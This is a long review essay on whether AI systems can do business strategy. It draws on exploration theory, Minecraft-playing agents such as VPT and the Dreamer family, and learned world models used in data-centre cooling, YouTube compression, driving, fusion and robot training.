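Knight used the distinction to explain profit. If everyone could calculate that the second shop would probably be profitable, other cafés would compete for the lease, and the landlord would raise the rent until most of that profit was gone. On this reasoning, a lasting profit requires being right about something that rivals can't calculate. A forecast that any rival can get from the same language model would not produce one.

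Felipe Csaszar, one of the special issue's editors, answers a similar objection with the example of the internet in 1995. It was becoming available to everyone, yet Amazon and Google built lasting advantages because they understood better what it made possible. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) makes a more general case for prediction, arguing that advantage comes from luck or foresight and that a firm can control only foresight. It cites evidence that firms which forecast better are also more productive. This correlation doesn't establish causation, since forecasting is easier in a calm market. But if some forecasters do reliably better than others on strategic questions, those questions aren't entirely unpredictable.

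### Options that nobody has listed

The owner can at least name what might happen to the offices. Selling beans by subscription is a harder case, because it isn't on the owner's list of actions. Halpern and colleagues gave their agent an "explore" action that may reveal such missing options, and worked out exactly when the agent can expect to find them.

They define D(j, t) as the probability that the t-th attempt to explore will reveal a new action, given that j actions remain undiscovered and every earlier attempt has failed. If one action is missing, the chance that it is still unknown after t attempts is

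Pr(still unknown) = [1 − D(1, 1)] × [1 − D(1, 2)] × … × [1 − D(1, t)]

Whether an algorithm can learn to play near-optimally depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play. If the sum grows without limit, an algorithm called URMAX can learn to play near-optimally.

Suppose the owner spends one evening a week trying to think of new ways to sell beans, and the first evening has a 25% chance of producing the subscription idea. Whether the owner eventually thinks of it depends on how quickly that chance declines over later evenings.

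| Chance on evening t | Sum of all the chances | Still unknown after 10 evenings | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | About 0.64 | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |
| 1/(t + 3) | No limit | 23% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

In the first row, which uses an example from Halpern and colleagues, the chance falls to 11% on the second evening and 6% on the third. Even an owner who kept trying for ever would be more likely than not to miss the idea. In the second row the chance falls more slowly, to 20% and then 17%, and an owner who keeps trying will almost always find the idea.

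The negative result holds even for an agent that knows that exactly one action is missing and how much reward that action would bring. Halpern and colleagues compare this to proving P ≠ NP, a conjecture about the limits of computation. Mathematicians know that a proof would be very valuable, but they don't know what the proof is.

The chance of discovery need not decline with each attempt. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each spot they rule out. An agent that tries actions at random from a finite, well-understood set has the same chance every time, so the sum of these chances grows without limit. Halpern and colleagues give learning to fly a helicopter as an example. In a search for a proof, however, each failure makes it more likely that no proof exists. The search for a new business model is probably closer to this case.

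Discovery can take a long time even when it is possible. URMAX explores each state until the discovery chances add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. For the shop's two states and a δ of 5%, that total is about 5.1. If each week of exploring had a constant 1% chance of success, URMAX would explore for 508 weeks when the shop has many regulars and another 508 when it has few, or almost 20 years in all.

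After discovering an action, URMAX must also try it often enough to learn its effects. To guarantee a result within 10% of the highest possible reward, it needs more than 500,000 trials of each action in each state, even in the simplest two-state problem. Practical algorithms need far fewer trials than this worst-case figure, but a business decision such as signing a ten-year lease allows only one trial.

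No firm knows its own discovery probabilities, so the owner can't use the theorem to decide whether to keep looking, but it does show what a language model would have to change. Asking a language model for ideas probably makes early discovery much more likely, and the subscription would soon come up. The chance of finding rarer ideas may be small and may fall quickly as the model repeats itself. McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, argues that language models are biased towards whatever appears most often in their training data, and that common settings for choosing each word exclude unusual continuations.

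A firm may also lack a reason to keep exploring. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of competition in which AI strategists choose business models from a catalogue and learn from the results. They settle on choices that seem best to them and can earn high profits for a long time while better business models in the catalogue remain untried. A person who adds a new business model can restart the learning. But if profits are high enough, managers may rationally decide to leave things as they are, a temptation that would remain if people replaced the AI.

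### People also learn from the past

Csaszar replies to Felin and Holweg that people, too, can learn only from past experience. Lakhani adds that the right comparison is with real executives, who rely on rules of thumb and incomplete information and rarely reason from a formal causal model. Even experts with plenty of feedback make many mistakes. In a study from his laboratory, experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities.

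This reply refutes the simplest version of the fourth view, because learning from the past can't by itself disqualify a strategist. But people may get something else from experience that AI systems lack. The sociologist James Evans suggests in the same debate that people are still better at picking up subtle cues that require being present. The owner who sees office workers look at the queue and walk away learns something that the till doesn't record.

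Language models, however, can propose actions that are missing from a firm's records, and some of their proposals impress experts. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) compared business plans from a leading start-up accelerator with versions written by GPT-3.5, and evaluators preferred the model's versions. Allen and McDonald put the difference at 0.14 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the model's plan would win about 54% of randomly chosen pairings. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so current models may do much better. But ratings measure only how good a plan looks, and if Gius is right that successful start-ups divide the judges, the average rating predicts success poorly.

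Choosing among the proposals seems harder than producing them. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues describe a test in which Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam asked people and eight language models to find analogies for business problems. People missed many valid analogies but rarely chose a false one, while the language models found nearly all the valid ones but added many that didn't fit. In another experiment in the special issue, managers who used a language model considered more factors but showed no better foresight. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman cites several studies in which the models' ideas were less novel than people's. In Allen and McDonald's business simulation, the newest models of late 2025 invested too little in a new technology.

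### New mathematics and the problem of checking

McBride writes that language models cannot make scientific or strategic breakthroughs because of how they work. This is no longer tenable for science. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in November 2026 that this exponent is 9/4, meaning that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. Decades of human work had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true answer to be 2. A system that could only repeat the prevailing opinion of its training texts would not have found this. Felin's model of 1633 was supposed to be unable to reach this kind of result.

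The result carries over to strategy only in part. It shows that an AI system can find valuable things that its training data do not contain, even in a search space as large as the one Felin describes. But mathematics has an almost perfect test for a new idea. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day. Thousands of wrong attempts do little harm when a system has such a checker, because it needs only one correct attempt.

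Suppose a system produces 1,000 proposals and only one is excellent. A perfect checker will find it. A judge who always recognises the excellent proposal, but also approves 5% of the others, will pass about 51. In mathematics, someone could check those 51 again more carefully, but if they are plans for a second shop, the owner would have to choose one and sign a lease.

Csaszar accepts this and concludes that strategy scholars should make strategy easier to verify. He proposes scoring AI systems on how well they predict the stock market's reaction to strategic announcements and the results of product launches. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues expect firms to hand decisions to AI where they can measure its performance and limit the damage from mistakes, whether or not it reasons as people do. Such scores would improve the judge in the example, perhaps a great deal. But firms announce only the strategies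 they have decided to pursue, so a system could predict the outcomes of those strategies very well and still judge a plan that no firm has tried poorly.

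## What Minecraft gives a learner that a firm does not

An agent learning Minecraft has two advantages that a firm does not. The game's rules don't change while the agent is learning them, and the agent starts with a complete list of the buttons it can press. Minecraft is the usual example of an open-ended game, but it is open-ended only in the sense that it offers a great deal to do. Its worlds are practically endless, players can make hundreds of items, and they choose their own goals, which makes it look more like business than Go does.

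### The diamond task

Researchers have concentrated on one goal, finding a diamond. The player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and must collect 12 items: a log, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and the diamond. Each tool gives access to the next material. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, for example, but not diamonds. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

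Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes 12 steps in sequence, so an agent that completed each step 90% of the time would succeed in only 28% of its attempts.

Three systems have found diamonds in Minecraft by learning from very different data. OpenAI's came first, and *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how it learned from videos of people playing. Two later versions of Dreamer use world models. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, and *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4.

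| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human play used for training | 70,000 hours of web video, 2,000 hours of recorded play | None | 2,541 hours of recorded play |
| Its own play in the game | 194,000 hours | 1,400 hours | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | 25 simplified actions | Mouse and keyboard |
| Length of an episode | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
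| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The success rates aren't directly comparable, because the episodes differ in length and DreamerV3 played an easier version of the game.

### Copying people first

OpenAI paid people to play Minecraft while it recorded the screen, the keys and the mouse. From these recordings, a network learned to infer each action from the video before and after it. This network then labelled videos from the web with actions, and a second network learned to predict a player's next action from the preceding video. Neither network is a world model, because neither predicts the result of an action.

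With imitation alone, the agent made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the paid players made 5.44. Baker and colleagues therefore trained it further on videos of the early game, then with reinforcement learning over 1.3 million episodes, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. After this training, it found diamonds slightly more often than human players with the same goal, who found them in 15% of episodes. The human players went on to make the pickaxe in 12% of episodes, but the agent did so in only 2.5%.

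Reinforcement learning without imitation earned almost no reward. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and an agent that attacked at random half the time would manage this about once in a billion billion attempts.

### Learning from scratch

DreamerV3 learned to play Minecraft without copying human play. It played in 64 worlds at once, for a total of 100 million steps, and trained its policy on imagined rollouts. In each episode, it earned one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items.

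The intermediate points mattered because DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997 per step. At 20 steps a second, a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of an immediate one, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for almost nothing. Without the 11 intermediate points, an agent holding its first log would have had almost no incentive to make a pickaxe.

Hafner and colleagues also simplified the game. Crafting an item takes a single action instead of a series of mouse movements, and blocks break within a few steps. At normal speed, breaking a wooden block could require choosing the same action 400 times in a row. An agent choosing at random among 25 actions would have about a 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ chance of doing this. The researchers argue that holding down a button isn't what makes Minecraft an interesting challenge. That's reasonable, but the change removed an obstacle the agent could not have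 overcome by chance, and only somebody who already understood the game could have known to remove it.

DreamerV3 found at least one diamond in all 10 training runs. An earlier version of the paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, reports that at the end of training the agents found one in only 0.4% of episodes. These results are consistent because an agent with a 0.4% chance in each episode has a 98% chance of finding at least one diamond in 1,000 episodes. DreamerV3 can therefore discover a long chain of useful steps, but it can't reliably complete one. For a firm that could try a strategy only once, the success rate per episode is the more relevant figure.

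Three model-free programs given the same number of steps as DreamerV3 found no diamonds. They scored between 5.1 and 7.1 points per episode, compared with DreamerV3's 9.1, which suggests that the world model made better use of limited experience. Where steps run quickly, a model-free agent can take more of them. The agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) found diamonds in 35% of episodes after practising for 10 billion steps in Craftax-Classic, a fast and much simpler game in the style of Minecraft.

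### Learning only from recordings

Dreamer 4 comes closest to the position of a firm that has records but can't experiment. It trained entirely on play that OpenAI had recorded, and didn't interact with the real game until the researchers tested it. The world model learned to predict the video from past images and actions. The agent began by imitating the players, then practised inside the model.

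Practice in the world model raised the share of episodes with an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. It also produced seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes, compared with none from imitation alone, but with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%. The improvement in iron pickaxes is firmer evidence that an agent can use a world model to outperform the people in its records, or at least its own imitation of them.

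The researchers gave Dreamer 4 an ordered list of 25 subgoals, such as collecting three pieces of iron ore, so it did not have to work out a strategy. The recordings it learned from also included players who had reached those subgoals. When a person played inside its world model, 14 of 16 tasks worked, such as building a wall, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the model held only the last 9.6 seconds in memory and sometimes changed the items in the player's inventory.

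### Results in 2026

Language models can supply the kind of strategy that people wrote out for Dreamer 4. In *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (Tang, Allen and colleagues, 2026), a language model that can interpret images gives short instructions, and a controller based on DreamerV3 carries them out. Across seven environments, including the diamond task, this combination worked better than the controller alone or a language model that chose every movement. The controller still had to learn by playing in each environment.

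A much larger success came without a learned world model. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, after 27 hours and 14 minutes. They had diamonds within two hours. The agents, which ran on a Google language model, wrote 2,783 short programs for Mineflayer, a library that controls a player. They read the results as text, so they didn't have to interpret images or steer. Nobody gave them a strategy, but people have written a great deal about Minecraft, and the model had probably learned much of it in training. The game was on the Easy setting, and this was a single run, so it doesn't give a success rate.

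Faldor and colleagues write that complex enterprise tasks demand the same long-horizon coding and coordination. The run is good evidence that agents can sustain both for more than a day. However, some of the agents' methods would not work on people. To collect one ingredient, they had to kill Endermen, tall creatures that teleport towards anyone who looks at them. The agents waited in shelters too low for Endermen to enter. This kept working because Endermen don't learn, whereas a competitor would soon avoid the trap.

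The dragon killed the agents 69 times. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped to their deaths so that the game would reset it, then returned to their beds and tried again. They died 605 times in all, or about once every 11 minutes for each agent.

### Minecraft and a firm compared

| | Minecraft | A firm | Would more data make up for the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed | Change with technology, law and competition | Not if they change faster than data arrives |
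| Restarts | A new world, or a saved copy of an old one | None | Partly |
| Speed | 20 steps a second | Weekly or quarterly decisions | Yes |
| Parallel copies | 64 in DreamerV3's training | One firm, perhaps with many shops | Yes |
| Logs | Every image and action | Sales and messages, but few of the reasons for decisions | Partly |
| Score | Researchers choose it | Owners and managers may disagree | No |
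| Reward along the way | A point for each item | Early signs that may mislead | Partly |
| List of actions | Complete | Incomplete | No |
| Other minds | Creatures with fixed behaviour | Customers, staff and rivals who adapt | No |
| Cost of a mistake | Lost items and time | Possibly bankruptcy | No |

A firm makes decisions slowly and can't run parallel copies of itself, but these limits only reduce the amount of data it can learn from. A shop that could change the price of its beans every second would face the same learning problem and solve it sooner.

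Besides giving a learner more attempts, restarts let researchers compare agents from the same starting situation. *EviCraft* (2026), which tested six language models over 600 runs, repeatedly started agents from saved copies of the same 10 worlds. It compared agents that knew only what they had perceived with agents that received data from the game itself. A shop can't repeat the same day with a different price. It can alternate prices at random over many weeks, which gives a similar comparison on average but takes more data.

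More data makes up for gaps in a log only if the gaps don't bias the log. A shop whose till fails on random days can wait for more days of sales, but if nobody records why the owner cut prices, more records may only repeat a misleading pattern.

Rewards for early steps have a similar weakness. Researchers can trust a reward for making an iron pickaxe in Minecraft because they know a player needs one to mine a diamond. A coffee shop could reward its agent for every loyalty card it issues, but the agent might issue thousands while the shop still loses money.

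The remaining differences change the kind of problem, so more sales records won't remove them. The rules can change faster than the agent can collect data about them. More data can't give the agent an action it lacks, reverse a bankruptcy or determine whether the owners should prefer profit now or growth later. Customers and rivals may also respond to the agent's policy itself, so what it learned under one policy may not hold under another.

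### Counting the trials

A firm that makes one decision a week makes 520 in ten years, and a firm that makes one a quarter makes 40. DreamerV3 trained for 100 million steps in Minecraft, about 190,000 times the weekly firm's total and 2.5 million times the quarterly firm's. OpenAI's agent used 14 billion steps of reinforcement learning, about 27 million times the weekly firm's total.

These ratios exaggerate the gap, because a step in Minecraft lasts a twentieth of a second and turning the camera slightly is a much smaller decision than setting a price. It's fairer to count choices such as which of the 12 items to get next. DreamerV3's training covered at least 2,778 episodes, or roughly 33,000 such choices. That is still 64 times as many as a firm that decides weekly makes in ten years, and more than 800 times as many as one that decides quarterly. The firm also gets only one episode, because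 it can't start its ten years again.

Prior knowledge can shrink the gap much further. The team that defeated the dragon wrote only about five times as many programs as the firm that decides weekly makes decisions. This is the best argument from Minecraft for the third view, that language models can supply what an agent would otherwise have to learn by trial. But the team also needed to be able to continue after 605 deaths, and no firm can fail that often on anything important.

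### When a firm can pool its data

A firm can learn from more than one history. A chain of 1,000 coffee shops that each set a price every week makes 520,000 pricing decisions in ten years, and it could also combine records across customers or buy them from other companies. Minecraft agents already pool data this way. DreamerV3 trained in a new world each episode, but wood and iron behaved the same in every world.

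Zhu writes the dynamics in a form that makes the assumption clear:

s′ ~ p(· | s, a, e)

Here e stands for a particular environment, such as one coffee shop. Pooling is valid if the same function p describes all the shops and the differences in e that matter can be inferred from the data. Suppose a high price gives shops near offices an 80% chance of having many regulars the next week, but shops in residential areas only a 20% chance. With equal numbers of each, a model that ignores location will estimate 50%, which is wrong for every shop. Adding more shops will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error. If the records include location, the model can learn both figures.

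Dreamer 4 provides some evidence that knowledge can carry over between environments. In one experiment, the researchers gave the world model video of three Minecraft realms but included the players' actions only for the ordinary world. The other two realms look very different, yet on one measure of image accuracy, the model gained 76% as much there as it would have with all the actions. But in an earlier trial without any video of the other realms, it predicted one of them poorly. A chain entering a new country might similarly benefit from watching local shops before it opens its own, if customers there respond to prices in much the same way as its existing customers.

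Events that affect many shops at once make pooled data less informative. If the results of any two shops in the same week have a correlation of ρ, then n shops charging the same price tell the chain as much about the average result as this number of independent shops:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 5% between shops, 1,000 shops provide about as much information as 20 independent ones, and 10,000 provide hardly any more. The chain can avoid much of this problem by randomly assigning different prices to shops in the same week. A heatwave then affects both groups, so it largely drops out of the comparison. This works only if the shops don't share customers. If a $4 sandwich at one shop draws customers from another in the chain, the comparison will overstate the benefit of the lower price.

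Records from other companies may also leave out companies that went bankrupt. Suppose 100 firms try a strategy. It succeeds at 20, fails at 50 that stay in business, and bankrupts the other 30. If only the survivors' records are for sale, the success rate will appear to be 29% (20 of 70) instead of 20%.

Pooling data across shops also doesn't help with decisions that apply to the whole chain. A chain with 1,000 shops still merges with a rival only once, and its headquarters still makes only 40 quarterly decisions in ten years. Learning from other chains' mergers would help if those chains were similar enough. Pooling therefore supports the second view more than the first, because it supplies the most data for decisions that each shop or customer repeats.

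### Three remaining disputes

Researchers disagree about whether learned models work in the physical world. Minecraft agents are tested in the same software they trained in, with no worn parts or dirty cameras. In *Q-Learning with World Models*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue that many model-based methods have relied on abundant simulated data. They warn that a policy trained on imagined rollouts inherits the model's errors, and that this gets worse with longer tasks and more complex images. They train their policy only on real experience and use the world model only to choose among the actions the policy proposes.

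A second dispute is whether records can reveal the effect of actions nobody tried. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of players who had already done every task it was tested on, and it saw the same screen they had seen. A firm's records often contain no examples of the action it is considering, and often leave out information its managers had when they made past decisions.

Unlike Minecraft's creatures, customers and rivals adapt to what a firm does, so a model that predicted their behaviour correctly before the firm acted could be wrong soon afterwards.

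## How well learned models work on machines, robots and vehicles

Learned models already help run some machines outside the laboratory, though most robots trained with them are still in laboratories. Google has cooled its data centres using neural networks that predict the effect of each setting. YouTube has compressed some of its video with a policy that MuZero learned, and some drivers use an assistance program trained in a learned simulator. In all three commercial uses, the learned model has a limited role. It either compares settings for one decision at a time or helps train a policy and is not used when the policy runs.

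### Cooling buildings and data centres

Cooling suits a learned model because the physics doesn't change and an energy meter supplies a reward within minutes. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes the system DeepMind developed to cool Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of different cooling actions, and chooses the settings that use the least energy within safety limits. This is a simple form of planning with a world model, like the coffee shop comparing two prices before choosing one.

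In 2016 Google reported that machine learning had cut its cooling energy by up to 40%. That is a best case, and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can save. Accurate predictions also don't guarantee savings, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that researchers rarely connect how accurately a model predicts with how much energy was saved.

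Google's system may not use reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source, because it may be predictive control, in which a model chooses the settings but no policy learns from reward. Two live experiments that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, a building-management company, are better documented. One was at a university's chiller plant, and the other was at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Cooling such buildings is harder than cooling a data centre, because demand changes as people come and go.

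In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) trained an agent offline because exploring in a live building would have been expensive and unsafe. The reward was minus the energy the chillers used in each five-minute step. They report energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. These figures are more informative than Google's 40% because they come from live A/B tests against the existing controls, but the tests were trials at two sites, not a lasting rollout.

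Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes using a physics-based simulator instead of a learned model. The simulator calculates temperatures and energy use from a building's geometry, materials and equipment. The training program starts from a recorded state, tries different airflow settings in the simulator, and trains the policy on the settings that score best. In a pilot that began in 2021, the policy controlled the airflow in one of Meta's data-centre regions. It cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and temperatures stayed within their limits.

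Meta points out that such a simulator covers conditions missing from the records and works for a data centre that has only just opened. A model that learns from records has neither advantage. But a firm can't copy Meta's solution for its market, because nobody has equations for how customers behave.

### Compressing video

YouTube's system is the most direct transfer of MuZero from games to a product. A program called a codec compresses each frame of a video at a level from 0 to 255. A lower level gives a better picture but uses more data, and the whole video has to fit a target size. If a clip begins with someone talking and ends with a sports highlight, a codec that uses too much data on the talking will blur the highlight. The choice for each frame therefore affects all the later frames, just as a move in Go affects the moves that follow.

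Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, trained an agent on 20,000 video clips of three to seven seconds. During training, the agent ran 200 simulations in its learned model before each choice. To combine the aims of high video quality and staying within a size limit, the researchers had the agent compete against its own past results. It scored +1 for beating its running average on a clip and −1 for doing worse, with the size limit taking priority over quality. For example, if its average attempt at a clip is within the limit and has a quality of 38 decibels, a new attempt at 38.5 decibels within the limit scores +1, but one at 39 decibels that exceeds the limit scores −1.

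MuZero's usual predictions of reward, value and policy were not enough here. Mandhane and colleagues also trained the model to predict measurements of the encoding, and found this crucial for learning the dynamics. This weakens the argument that a model need only predict what matters for the decision. When the only reward is a win or a loss at the end, a model may need to learn more about the process than the three usual predictions require.

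The researchers tested the policy on 3,062 other clips. The better of two versions needed 6.28% less data than the codec's standard method for the same quality, and exceeded the target size on 16% of clips, compared with 64% for the standard method. But they measured quality mainly by pixel error, which the agent had also learned to reduce. On VMAF, which is intended to reflect what viewers perceive, the saving was only 1.88%.

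The model was also used only during training. Searching before every frame would take too long, so the tested policy made the choice it rated most probable. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports that the system was running on a portion of YouTube's live traffic and had cut the amount of data by 4% on average. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reports further savings from extending the method to decisions about how to group frames.

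As a learning problem, compression is closer to Atari than to a market, because the codec is software and the agent could compress the same clip again to see exactly what a different choice would have done. The training method depends on these repeats, since the running average is a fair standard only after several attempts at each clip and target size.

### Driving

A car can't learn by crashing, so driving companies train their software in simulation. Comma.ai makes openpilot, a program that steers a car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a driving policy inside a learned simulator, which generates the camera view that would follow from the policy's steering. The training corrects the policy towards the path a human driver took, so the policy learns more by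 imitation than by reward.

Ordinary recordings mostly show people driving well, so a policy that only copies them learns little about how to recover when it drifts towards the edge of a lane. In the simulator, it can drift and learn to come back. Comma.ai has put policies trained this way into customers' cars, where a driver can take over at any moment. The world model is used in training but not installed in the cars, and MuZero's model is likewise left out of the system deployed at YouTube.

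Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, have built world models that generate situations for their software to face. In February 2026 Waymo announced a model that produces both camera images and laser-scanner readings, including scenes its cars almost never encounter, such as a tornado. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, says the listed uses of Wayve's GAIA-3 include testing driving policies. A generated tornado can reveal that a car's software responds badly to one, but a good response is weaker evidence that the software would handle a real tornado, because there are few recordings of real tornadoes to check the model against.

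Driving is more like business than cooling is, because other drivers react to what a car does. At least one system uses conventional software to simulate those reactions. In that system, OmniDreams generates what the car's sensors would detect, while the simulator it runs in, AlpaSim, handles the traffic and physics.

### Controlling a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a type of fusion reactor that holds a very hot gas, or plasma, in a magnetic field. Raising the pressure produces more fusion, but it can tear the magnetic field and end the reaction. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a network on records from DIII-D, a research tokamak in San Diego. The network uses the state of the plasma and the planned settings to predict the pressure and the risk of tearing a moment later.

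A second network was trained on these predictions. It was rewarded for raising the pressure while the predicted risk stayed below a threshold, and penalised when the risk went above it. The researchers then let this policy adjust the heating and the shape of the plasma in the real tokamak, where it kept the plasma stable under conditions that favour tearing. Although this was an experiment on a research machine rather than routine operation, it is one of the clearest successes for training in a learned model, because tokamak experiments are expensive and the equations of plasma physics take far too long to solve during one.

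### Robots that plan or learn on the hardware

In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues ran the Dreamer algorithm, without a simulator, on a four-legged robot that started on its back. The robot learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, because it practised in its world model between real movements. A model-free program given the same time learned to roll over but not to walk. When the researchers began pushing the Dreamer-trained robot, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or roll back onto its feet.

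Later work has started from video instead of from scratch. V-JEPA 2, a latent predictor of the kind LeCun favours, came from Meta while he worked there. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms to teach it the effects of actions. The robot receives a picture of the goal, and the program searches for movements whose predicted result is closest to that picture. Robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data picked up and placed objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. But the system was sensitive to camera position, and for tasks with several steps, people had to supply pictures of the intermediate goals.

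In 2026 researchers have put more effort into using learned models for practice. Jain and colleagues used one model for both practice and planning, and gained more from practice. Practice also takes place before the robot has to act, so the model can be large and slow.

### One robot experiment in detail

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR+*, trained one policy for six tasks on a pair of robot arms with three cameras. The tasks were pressing a button, standing a fallen bottle upright, moving a test tube between racks, putting flowers in a vase, stacking cups and folding a towel. The policy takes in the camera images, joint positions and a written instruction, and returns the next 16 target positions for the arms, which cover 1.6 seconds of movement.

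The researchers first guided the arms by hand through 100 demonstrations of each task, and the policy learned to copy them. They let the policy attempt each task 120 times and recorded all 720 attempts, including the failures. They used these recordings to train the world model, which they built from a general video generator with five billion parameters. For each prediction, the model receives five earlier views of the scene and the next eight target positions, and generates the next eight frames from all three cameras.

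Zhou and colleagues draw the robot's actions onto the images to make the model follow them closely. A circle marks where each gripper will be, its size shows the distance from the camera, and its colour shows how far the gripper is open. The first real frame also stays in the model's input throughout a rollout, so that the predictions don't gradually drift from what was on the table.

A separate image classifier for each task assigns the reward. It classifies the task as complete or incomplete using only the three current images, without the actions or earlier frames. The researchers trained it on the recorded attempts, labelling every frame from the moment of success onwards as positive and all other frames as negative. A rollout earns 1 if the classifier detects success at any point and 0 otherwise.

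One false detection is therefore enough to reward a failed rollout. If a classifier wrongly detected success in one frame in 1,000, and these errors were independent, it would reward about 22% of failed 250-frame rollouts.

During practice, the policy makes eight imagined attempts from the same recorded starting point. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the average of the group:

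Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Training used 50 updates with 512 imagined attempts each. The total, 25,600, was about 36 times the number of real attempts the model had learned from.

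The robot then performed each task 20 times with the old policy and 20 times with the new one. The success rate rose on all six tasks, and the average rose from 39.2% (47 of 120 attempts) to 55.8% (67 of 120). Twenty attempts are too few to measure the gain on any single task, but a difference this large over 120 attempts is unlikely to be luck.

Zhou and colleagues ran two policies on each of three tasks, 120 times in the model and 120 times on the robot, from the same starting images. Success rates in the model and on the robot had a correlation of 0.97, so the researchers could use the model to identify which combinations of policy and task worked best.

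The hardware experiment doesn't show whether another use of the 720 attempts would have helped as much. A test in which a conventional simulator stood in for the real world gives better evidence.

| Training on two simulated tasks, from random starting positions | Adjusting a bottle | Clicking a bell |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations only | 71% | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning in the target environment, same number of trials as the world model had | 69% | 79% |
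| Practice in the world model | 92% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning in the target environment, no limit on trials | 95% | 99% |

Training in the learned model worked much better than training directly in the environment when trials were scarce, and slightly worse when they were unlimited. This supports the main argument for learning a model, which is that it makes better use of limited data.

The policy also had to explore carefully inside the model, because an agent in a learned model learns most from new actions that resemble the data. Varying each target position independently makes the arms jitter, and the recordings contain little jitter, so the model predicts its effects badly. The researchers instead shifted all 16 positions in a block by the same random amount. When they varied the positions independently, the policy succeeded only 74% and 86% of the time on the same two tasks.

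### Learned simulators against hand-built ones

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, asked whether practice in a learned model beats practice in a hand-written simulator. One of the researchers, Sherry Yang, argues for learned models wherever trials are costly. The team trained their world model on a large shared collection of recordings from many robots. The policy practised in it for up to 40 steps at a time, and GPT-4o, a language model, scored each attempt 0 or 1 from the generated frames. The researchers then tested the policies on a real robot arm, 50 times on each of four tasks.

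| Task on the real robot | Copying only | Copying, with successful imagined attempts added | Practice in a hand-built simulator | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put a toy eggplant in a sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put a toy eggplant in a basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

The policy that practised in the world model did better than the one that practised in the hand-built simulator on three of the four tasks, even though it had not trained on any of them and the simulator included copies of all four. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to give partial rewards in the simulator, where the policy seldom completed most of the tasks. Copying the best imagined attempts (second column) added almost nothing, so most of the gain came from learning from failures as well as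 successes.

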